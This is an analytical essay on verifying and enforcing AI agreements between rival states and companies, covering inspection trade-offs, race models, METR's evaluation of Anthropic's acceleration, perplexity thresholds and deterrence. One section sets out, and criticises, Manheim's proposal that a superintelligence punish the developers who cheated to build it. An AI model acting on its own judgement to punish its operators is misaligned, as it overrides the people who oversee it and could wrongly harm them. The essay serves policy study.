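Inspections of AI development can reveal how to reproduce a system as well as where to attack it. An inspector who learns why a training run succeeded may be able to help his own country repeat it, whereas knowing where a missile is located wouldn't help him build one. The leader has more to lose from such leaks than the follower, so it will tend to offer less access, even though the follower has the most reason to worry about what the leader is doing.

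Better technology does not necessarily resolve doubts about cheating. Daley argues that AI tools for analysing inspection records will find more signs of cheating but will also extract more secrets from the same records. A state that knows this will hand over less, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite the remaining doubt and demand more. His argument is weaker against methods that limit what information leaves the inspected site.

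### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

So far, seeing more has made war less likely, but it may not make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

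If two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and both know who is ahead and by how much, the leader risks defeat if it sets its safety level higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.1 and a safety level of 0.3, for example, it would lose to a follower that dropped all precautions. The leader therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster if it is 0.1 ahead and a 20% risk if it is 0.8 ahead. Solving the model for these two teams gives the following average risks, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the stated range.

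| What the teams know | Average risk, capability from 0 to 1 | Average risk, capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

It is safer here for a team not to know where it stands in the race. The team may be so far ahead or behind that cutting corners on safety wouldn't change who wins, so it would be giving up some safety for certain in exchange for a small extra chance of winning. Once the team learns that the race is close, the same cut may decide the outcome.

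Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study a more general race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that revealing capabilities can let rivals relax if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to take more risks if they discover they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage does more to decide the winner.

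Both models are about racing and leave out agreements and retaliation. They give a reason not to publish every developer's exact position while nothing restrains the developers, but no reason to withhold information from inspectors once there is an agreement to enforce. A government might speed up if an inspection showed that its rival was close behind, or hold back if it showed that the rival was complying. Information about compliance is therefore safer to share than information about rank, though a good measure of one often reveals the other.

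### What METR found inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, came closer than any outside group before it to measuring what a leading developer had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with data from Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR's report, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

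The best-documented figure for the acceleration comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on the index ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

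That last finding strongly supports Arnold. A foreign agency that watched Anthropic's data centres could have measured the growth in computing power perfectly and still missed the faster pace of progress. Late inspections also miss more, since at twice the old speed a three-month delay covers what used to be six months of progress.

The public evidence also did not show the acceleration clearly. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump and an otherwise steady rate. The scores of unreleased models made that reading untenable. According to The Indian Express, METR's report covers three such models from 2026, whose training finished between July and October. The public therefore learned of the oldest from a cooperating developer about three months after its training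 finished.

The public and private figures differ, but they are well within each other's margin of error. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for a small model, Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. But METR also read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied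 substantially on evidence that readers could not see.

METR's November report has the same difficulty. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, figures on training and staffing, and about fifteen interviews, and it submitted roughly a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, METR could disclose only that redactions existed and which findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

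This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off inside a single company. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it would also suit a company with something embarrassing to hide, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. It has considerable doubts about its own findings, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an informal poll, staff estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

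A more basic limit of the assessment as a test of detection is that Anthropic invited METR in. An evaluator who needs an invitation will not uncover a programme whose owner refuses access. Outsiders could learn something from a refusal only if other developers routinely accepted evaluators, which is one argument for the industry's recent pledges to admit embedded evaluators.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

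Seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended comparing developers by the perplexity of their base models. This would reveal how far a developer had got without revealing its methods. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a system learns to predict a very large body of text, before its developer trains it further to reason or to be a useful assistant.

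Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers take a text that the model has not trained on and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15. It would be roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

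The table gives OpenAI's figures, with perplexities that assume natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further, unknown capabilities |

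Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and then to set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither the first limit nor a date. Developers track the score throughout training, so, unlike with tests of finished models, they could see that they were approaching a limit and stop before reaching it.

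Measuring perplexity would miss a great deal, however, because reasoning training greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, as OpenAI concedes. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Over those years OpenAI's models went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving research problems. An inspector who relied on perplexity alone would have seen little of this progress.

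Comparisons between companies are also difficult. According to Mint's *Explained*, scores are usually comparable only if the models predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which may be harder for rivals' models to predict for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Comparison is still possible. Microsoft reportedly scored one of its base models at 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But Microsoft's AI chief warned that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. A common test would need a text that every developer's models could be tested on and none had been trained on.

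Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach that minimum, OpenAI expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability. A limit that looked only slightly looser could then permit a much more capable model.

The main weakness of using scores to detect hidden capability is that a score measures only the model the developer submits and cannot rule out that the developer has a better one. OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. Pachocki acknowledged that it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he thought the benefit to shared safety standards outweighed this. Anthropic let METR publish how fast its models were improving but withheld the reasons, so it seems to have set a similar limit on disclosure. Both companies were more willing to disclose results than methods, and an agreement between rivals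 might have to start with results too.

### Proving that something is absent

Inspectors can prove that someone cheated by finding an undeclared model, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that everyone complied. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

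Suppose there were twenty ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, they would have a 15% chance of finding it with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. If five were tests, their chance of finding at least one would be 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. With seven inspections, they could therefore come close to ruling out a programme of testing, but they could easily miss a single test. Whether inspectors of AI would need to detect a single hidden project depends on how large a project has to be to matter.

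South Africa is a more encouraging precedent. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and admitted the program in 1993. International inspectors could not search the whole country for more, so they compared the enrichment plants' operating records with the stock of enriched uranium and found nothing to suggest that any was missing. This worked because a bomb requires a material that is hard to make and possible to measure, and because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

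Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium, and like uranium, they come from a few factories that are difficult to build. But training a forbidden model doesn't use up a chip or make it look different from any other. Counting chips can therefore put an upper limit on how much anyone could have done in secret, and other methods are needed to establish what the declared chips did.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a method for verifying how a model was trained. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors could rerun short stretches between snapshots to check that the declared program and data produced the declared model. Cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware certifies what it has run, might provide similar assurance without revealing the details to a rival. Some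 AI chips already have attestation features, but nobody has shown that these would withstand a determined government.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power data | That a large site exists, and its rough size | What the machines are doing | In use |
| Chip registers and counts | How much computing power a country has declared | Undeclared chips, and how the declared ones are used | Feasible, but needs laws and access |
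| Data-centre logs | When large training runs took place | How good the resulting models are | Feasible with access |
| Reruns and attestation | That declared chips did the declared work | Work on any other chips | Research and early products |
| Evaluators inside a developer | How fast capability is growing, including in unreleased models | Whatever the developer withholds | Tried at Anthropic |
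| Shared perplexity scores | How strong a submitted base model is | Gains after pretraining, and other models | Proposed, with no common test |

The methods that need the least consent also reveal the least about capability. A treaty that relied on the methods in the first two rows could probably detect a new site the size of today's largest data centres, but not a sudden improvement in a developer's methods at an existing site. Adding logs and reruns would make it harder to misuse declared machines. Evaluators could then notice that a developer was progressing faster than its computing power explained, as METR did.

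Whether these methods are fast enough depends on how long a secret advance takes to become decisive. A lag like the three months before the public learned of Anthropic's unreleased model would be tolerable if that took a year. It would be too long in the two-week intelligence explosion that Forethought fears could follow a long build-up of chips. Continuous reporting could shorten the delay, but it would cost money and expose secrets, the two factors that limit monitoring in Gan's model.

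Daley imagines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size without capping them. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask to visit a site if the two didn't match. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing. But he expects the agreement to appeal only to states that doubt a small lead would last. A country that thought its lead could become permanent would believe that warning its rivals meant giving up that lead.

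## Whether a winner can still be punished or bound

A country that expects a permanent lead also has less reason to fear punishment. Sanctions and renewed racing hurt a country only if it still needs other people or could still lose to them. If the first country to build superintelligence would no longer need anyone, its rivals have to hurt it before it finishes. Suppose their sanctions would take two years to do any harm, and the country expects to be out of reach in one. It then expects to lose nothing, however harsh the sanctions are.

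If both sides know which advance will be decisive, restraint can fail long before it, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Each side expects the other to cheat at the decisive advance, because the loser will be unable to respond, so neither has a reason to hold back at the advance before it, and so on back to the start. Restraint can survive if nobody knows which advance will be decisive. If each advance has a one-in-ten chance of ending the contest, a cheater still faces a nine-in-ten chance that its rivals will be able to respond.

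### Why shared ruin may not restrain a race

Even a state that nobody can punish might hold back for fear of a disaster that would ruin it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that this fear does not work in a race to AGI as it does between nuclear powers.

Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be what victory would be worth, π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, *D* the damage if it retaliates, and *I* the cost of attacking. If the state waits, peace continues and it loses nothing. Attacking pays only if π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is greater than zero, so *V* must exceed

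(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory must be worth more than 910 to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success (π), but only more than about 12 if the chance is 90%. Weapons that are hard to destroy therefore deter a strike by lowering π.

For AGI, let *V* be the value of deploying it first, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the damage that each state suffers if it is not. The state that deploys first has the same expected payoff as the nuclear attacker. But waiting no longer guarantees safety, because the rival may deploy an unsafe AGI that ruins both states. If the rival is certain to deploy and the winner takes everything, waiting is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The state then faces the same expected loss from unsafe AGI whether it deploys first or waits, so that loss cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π.

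| Chance of success or safety (π) | Value needed for a nuclear first strike, *D* = 100 | The same, *D* = 200 | Value needed to deploy AGI first, any *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 23.3 | 1.1 |

If *D* is 100 and AGI is worth 5 and 90% likely to be safe, a state expects to lose 6.5 by deploying it. The state deploys anyway because it expects to lose 10 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 1.1 to 12.2, and raising *D* widens it.

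The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If both waited, neither would lose anything. Tan's defence is that he is describing a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice of whether to start one. A small change to his formula shows how much this matters. If *q* is the chance that the rival deploys when the state waits, the value needed becomes

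(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

With π at 0.9 and *D* at 100, this is 1.1 if the rival is certain to deploy, 2.2 if it is 90% likely to, 6.7 if it is 50% likely to, and 12.2, as in the nuclear case, if it is certain to wait. The prospect of shared ruin can therefore restrain a state that thinks holding back would help prevent it.

Inspections could give it that confidence, and Tan agrees that they would help while both states are far from AGI. He expects a sprint near the end, because a state that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Sytsma and Moon also found that verification weakens as AGI approaches.

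A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to deploy first. Suppose it thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. It expects to lose 20 if the rival deploys, but only 11 if it deploys its own AGI, even if that AGI is worthless. Convincing this state that *D* is larger would make it hurry. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

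He suggests two ways of changing them. In the first, a regulator would require developers to lodge a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2*D*, or 200 in the example, for a developer to take account of both states' losses. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. But in his formula the developer pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, while in his proposal it forfeits the deposit either way. Losing 20 for certain would deter a developer as much as a 10% risk of losing 200, so the deposit could be much smaller than he calculates.

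The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of it for the same effect. A company might have to honour a contract to share it, but a state that had gained power over everyone else could keep the whole prize, and that is the case that makes the race so dangerous.

### Whether the loser could still retaliate

Tan assumes that the loser ends up with almost nothing. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagree that AI would probably leave a nuclear power with so little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they point out that fear of nuclear retaliation has made it difficult for states to impose their will fully on nuclear-armed rivals. An AI leader would have to overcome that fear. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* accordingly defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once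 without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even a strike that was 95% effective would leave Russia or China able to inflict vast damage. If a rival had 400 warheads, for example, 20 would survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 400, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each one, assuming the chances were independent.

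No leader could be so sure of preventing retaliation without a test, and Rodriguez notes that an attacker cannot test a first strike or malware campaign on its actual target. The most plausible method may be a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and hard to destroy. But some states have systems designed to retaliate even if those networks fail.

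Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. This is weaker evidence, because the monopoly lasted only four years and the country had few bombs for much of that time.

The opposing case is that AI could change military technology faster than rivals can adapt. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader might then build what it needed for a disarming strike before its rivals could build countermeasures. According to the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, progress in the past was slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate.

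Submarines are important here because they are hard to find. To motivate discussion, a paper hosted by OpenAI considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Rivals might also use AI to make submarines quieter or decoys cheaper, so faster research threatens deterrence most when one side has much more of it.

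Horowitz (2026) likewise thinks that AI's effect on strategic stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case seems stronger for the next few years, because a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time. It is less certain in a world where one state can do decades of military research in a year.

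A losing government with a secure arsenal might launch nuclear weapons to prevent conquest, but it would be unlikely to do so because foreign AI companies had taken over its markets. In Tan's model, if the loser keeps a quarter of the prize, the value needed for deployment rises only from 1.1 to 2.2, while if it keeps 45%, the value rises to 11. Nuclear deterrence could therefore stop a winner from destroying its rivals without doing much to slow the race.

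### What would make a promise of restraint believable

Rivals may attack because they fear domination, even if domination is impossible. Patell and Guest ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals beforehand that it would leave them alone. In their model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival, B, can start a preventive war in which each side loses *c*. If B waits and A uses the advantage against it, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by doing this, while a restrained A gains nothing. B cannot tell which kind of A it faces.

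One way to reassure B is to tie A's hands, which means having A make a promise that would hurt it to break. Suppose *V*<sub>D</sub> is 100 and A would lose 30 by breaking the promise. An aggressive A would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, break its word and still be 70 better off. B can work this out, so the promise does not reassure it. The loss must be at least 100, because with anything less an aggressive winner would still gain by breaking its word.

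Spending money upfront (a sunk cost) does not solve the problem. If war would cost A 20, a restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because avoiding war also gives it a chance to gain 100 later. Any payment too large for an aggressive A would therefore also be too large for a restrained A. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost this way.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive A? |
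|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on safety research | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit held abroad | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

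It is hard to make the penalty large enough because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Loss of reputation is also a weak deterrent against a winner. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary if doing so made the country safer or richer, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

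A government's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. B prefers waiting to war only if the chance that A will attack it is no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 20% risk. Suppose today's American government is certain to show restraint, but each election has a 10% chance of replacing it with an aggressive one that stays in power. The risk would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three, which is more than B can tolerate. But the aggressive government would also show restraint if it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain.

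Patell and Guest think weaker promises could still help, because B may doubt that it is in danger at all. Suppose B thinks a decisive advantage is 50% likely to be possible, the United States is 60% likely to obtain it if it is possible, and an American government that had it would be 40% likely to use it against B. The risk is then 12%, and B waits. If American success became obvious, B would be certain of the first two, and the risk would rise to 40%. American promises would then have to halve B's estimate of the third to prevent a war.

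American law could restrain a winner somewhat, depending on how it is written. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force and over secret operations, which presidents can sometimes keep from all but a handful of its members. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-designed weapons might not meet that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

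### Penalties that a winner could not cancel

A deposit with a third party would restrain the United States only if it could not get the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest's best candidate for such a deposit is computing power. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would therefore have to strike the rival and capture the chips at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

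The deposit also has to stay in place for as long as the danger lasts. If the host returned the chips on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. No one knows how many chips would be enough, because their value to the United States might fall once it had better ones at home. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as a possible deposit, since AI cannot produce more of them.

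They also consider an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if an American first strike is detected. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. A participant that reported a serious violation could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a state with a decisive advantage might disable the trigger, and an enemy might set it off by faking an attack.

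Another possibility is to make an attack physically difficult, which removes the need to impose a loss larger than the winner's gain. "Active shields" are weapons designed to fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version might disable a missile if it crossed into a rival's airspace. Rivals would need proof that the United States could not remove the restrictions and had no large stock of ordinary weapons elsewhere. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far outside normal national security policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. It would probably have to accept them while it still feared a preventive war, since a secure winner would not need to reassure anyone.

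### A superintelligence that punishes cheaters

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself do the punishing. Companies and countries would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an accepted agreement on AI should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence could learn about this from its training data. If it had ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them.

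Under the proposal, a cheater that won the contest would be punished by the superintelligence it had built. This would need no new inspectors or courts, though countries would still have to agree on the underlying rules. Manheim wants the punishment to exceed the gain, so that it can deter even a cheater that thinks enforcement is unlikely. Suppose cheating would bring 100, and a superintelligence that enforced the agreement would take away the 100 and impose a further loss of 50. The threat would deter a cheater that thinks enforcement is more than two-thirds likely. If the further loss were 400, a chance of just over 20% would be enough.

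But the cheater decides how to train the system. It could filter the agreement out of the training data or reward the system for obeying orders regardless of their history. Manheim concedes that developers might build an AI loyal only to them, but replies that this would be disastrous for them because a system that ignores agreements is not trustworthy. That might worry a cautious developer, but a ruler who wants obedience may see no contradiction in an AI that keeps its commitments only to him.

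Teaching AI systems to punish their operators has its own dangers. A system might wrongly conclude that its makers had cheated, or punish a government that resumed development because its rival had cheated first. Manheim claims only that a public agreement would shift incentives at least marginally. It could plausibly do so for developers who already doubt that they can control what they build, but those developers also have the most reason to hold back without an agreement.

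### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that both sides would want to keep during the race. The laggard stops its own research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, unless the new one is the breakthrough that ends the race. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. Under the bargain, the leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out new technology.

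Paying the laggard may not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid the laggard to do nothing, the gap between them would grow until the laggard could no longer compete, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard would expect this and rejoin the race before it was too late. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the two might never make a deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays as strong as at the beginning.

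Even so, the bargain may work only within a narrow range. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather share nothing, so they can agree only if the gap is exactly two. If the harm from defeat falls from 4 to 1 per period, they cannot agree at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. High stakes can therefore make this bargain easier, although they usually strengthen the temptation to cheat.

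Nobody knows which discovery will be the breakthrough, so the bargain does not unravel backward from a known end. In the example, the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the last, so the bargain lasts 25 periods on average. If that chance rose to 50%, the average would fall to five periods, and the laggard could expect much less knowledge from the bargain.

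The arrangement can survive imperfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal it. The laggard may still comply if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or damaging, since the leader already gives it older discoveries. In another version, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. This can also work, though an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

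Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the weapons, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected to giving up that option for nothing in return. The final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

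It is uncertain how much the exchange of technology contributed. American alliances also protected many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons, and some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. The treaty also differs from an AI bargain in that the laggards accepted that five countries would keep weapons they already had, and those five could deter one another.

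In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard accepts that its rival will be first to reach a breakthrough after which nobody can make another move. The laggard receives knowledge before then, but nothing restrains the winner afterwards. A government that expected the winner to destroy it would probably refuse this arrangement, and might prefer sabotage or war, which the model leaves out. It could instead demand that the leader keep many of its best chips on the laggard's territory, as a deposit of the kind Patell and Guest describe. But the laggard could seize those chips and use them to race.

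## Whether rival AI companies can deter one another

Companies have no territory on which to hold a rival's chips, and the law forbids them to sabotage its data centres. A developer that catches a rival locking in customers or hiding its best model can respond only with ordinary business measures. To deter the rival, a response has to come in time, harm the developer little enough that the rival expects it, and hurt the rival because of what it did. The table roughly rates six lawful responses on these three criteria.

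| Response | Speed | Cost to the sender | How well it fits the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own work | Months | High, and it adds to the shared danger | Badly, since rivals expect a race anyway |
| Cut off access to its products | Days to months | Lost sales | Well, if the offender depends on the sender |
| Sue | Often years | Legal fees, and possibly its own secrets | Well, if the conduct is unlawful |
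| Hire away staff | Weeks to months | Salaries | Fairly well, if the staff dislike the offence |
| Disclose what it knows | Days | Low, unless it exposes a source | Well for concealment, poorly for entrenchment |
| Lobby for rules | Months to years | The rules bind the sender too | Well, but they fall on everyone |

Threatening to speed up is a poor deterrent because companies do so readily anyway, and a rival that expects a race whatever it does loses nothing extra by cheating. Only a company that is already holding back can use this threat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down but that no single laboratory is in a position to slow down alone.

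The natural response to a rival's concealment is to disclose what it is hiding, but a company has to know what that is. It may find out from an employee who used to work for the rival, though his old contract probably forbids him to pass the information on. An accusation from a competitor also sounds self-interested.

Hiring may put pressure on rivals to change their practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claims those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and worries that candidates may praise such practices just to get the job. Hiring pressure also does little against a hidden model, because candidates can't object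 to a practice they don't know about.

### Cutting off access

In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of his AI developer xAI, announced that it would buy the start-up behind Cursor, an AI programming tool. It completed the $60 billion purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

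OpenAI could act within months because its contract let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. It aimed the withdrawal at one company but acknowledged that developers who used its models through Cursor would suffer most. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that these developers could still connect through their own OpenAI accounts. It also says that the withdrawal makes access to models a means of competing and strengthens OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex.

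OpenAI said it wanted to prevent misuse of its technology, and did not describe its action as deterrence. A threat meant to change SpaceX's behaviour would normally include something SpaceX could do to keep its access, but OpenAI named nothing. The offence was breach of contract, not entrenchment or concealment. The next buyer of a company that relies on OpenAI's models may be more careful, but that is speculation.

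OpenAI has acted faster against people who copy its models. Thousands of accounts tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, apparently to train another model on it. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that the activity began quietly on 1 July, surged on the 24th and 25th, and was over by the 28th. OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts and shared its findings with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These measures were mostly denial, because whoever lost the accounts could try again under other names.

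From 20 November, OpenAI's rules also explicitly forbid anyone to train competing models on its models' answers. This protects the company's research, but it also slows followers who catch up by copying. A leading company can therefore restrict access to its models to entrench itself, as well as to punish a rival for entrenching itself.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A company can write its response to rivals into its safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that this line drew criticism. According to The Decoder, any adjustment must not increase overall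 risk.

Like tit for tat, this clause makes one company's caution depend on another's. It could deter a rival that values OpenAI's caution. But suppose a rival considers safeguards a waste of time, and its own safeguards delay each release by three months. If it drops them, it gains a head start on one release. OpenAI may then drop its own safeguards and the two compete as before, so the rival has lost nothing it cared about. The proviso weakens the threat further, because the rival has less to fear from a response that adds no danger.

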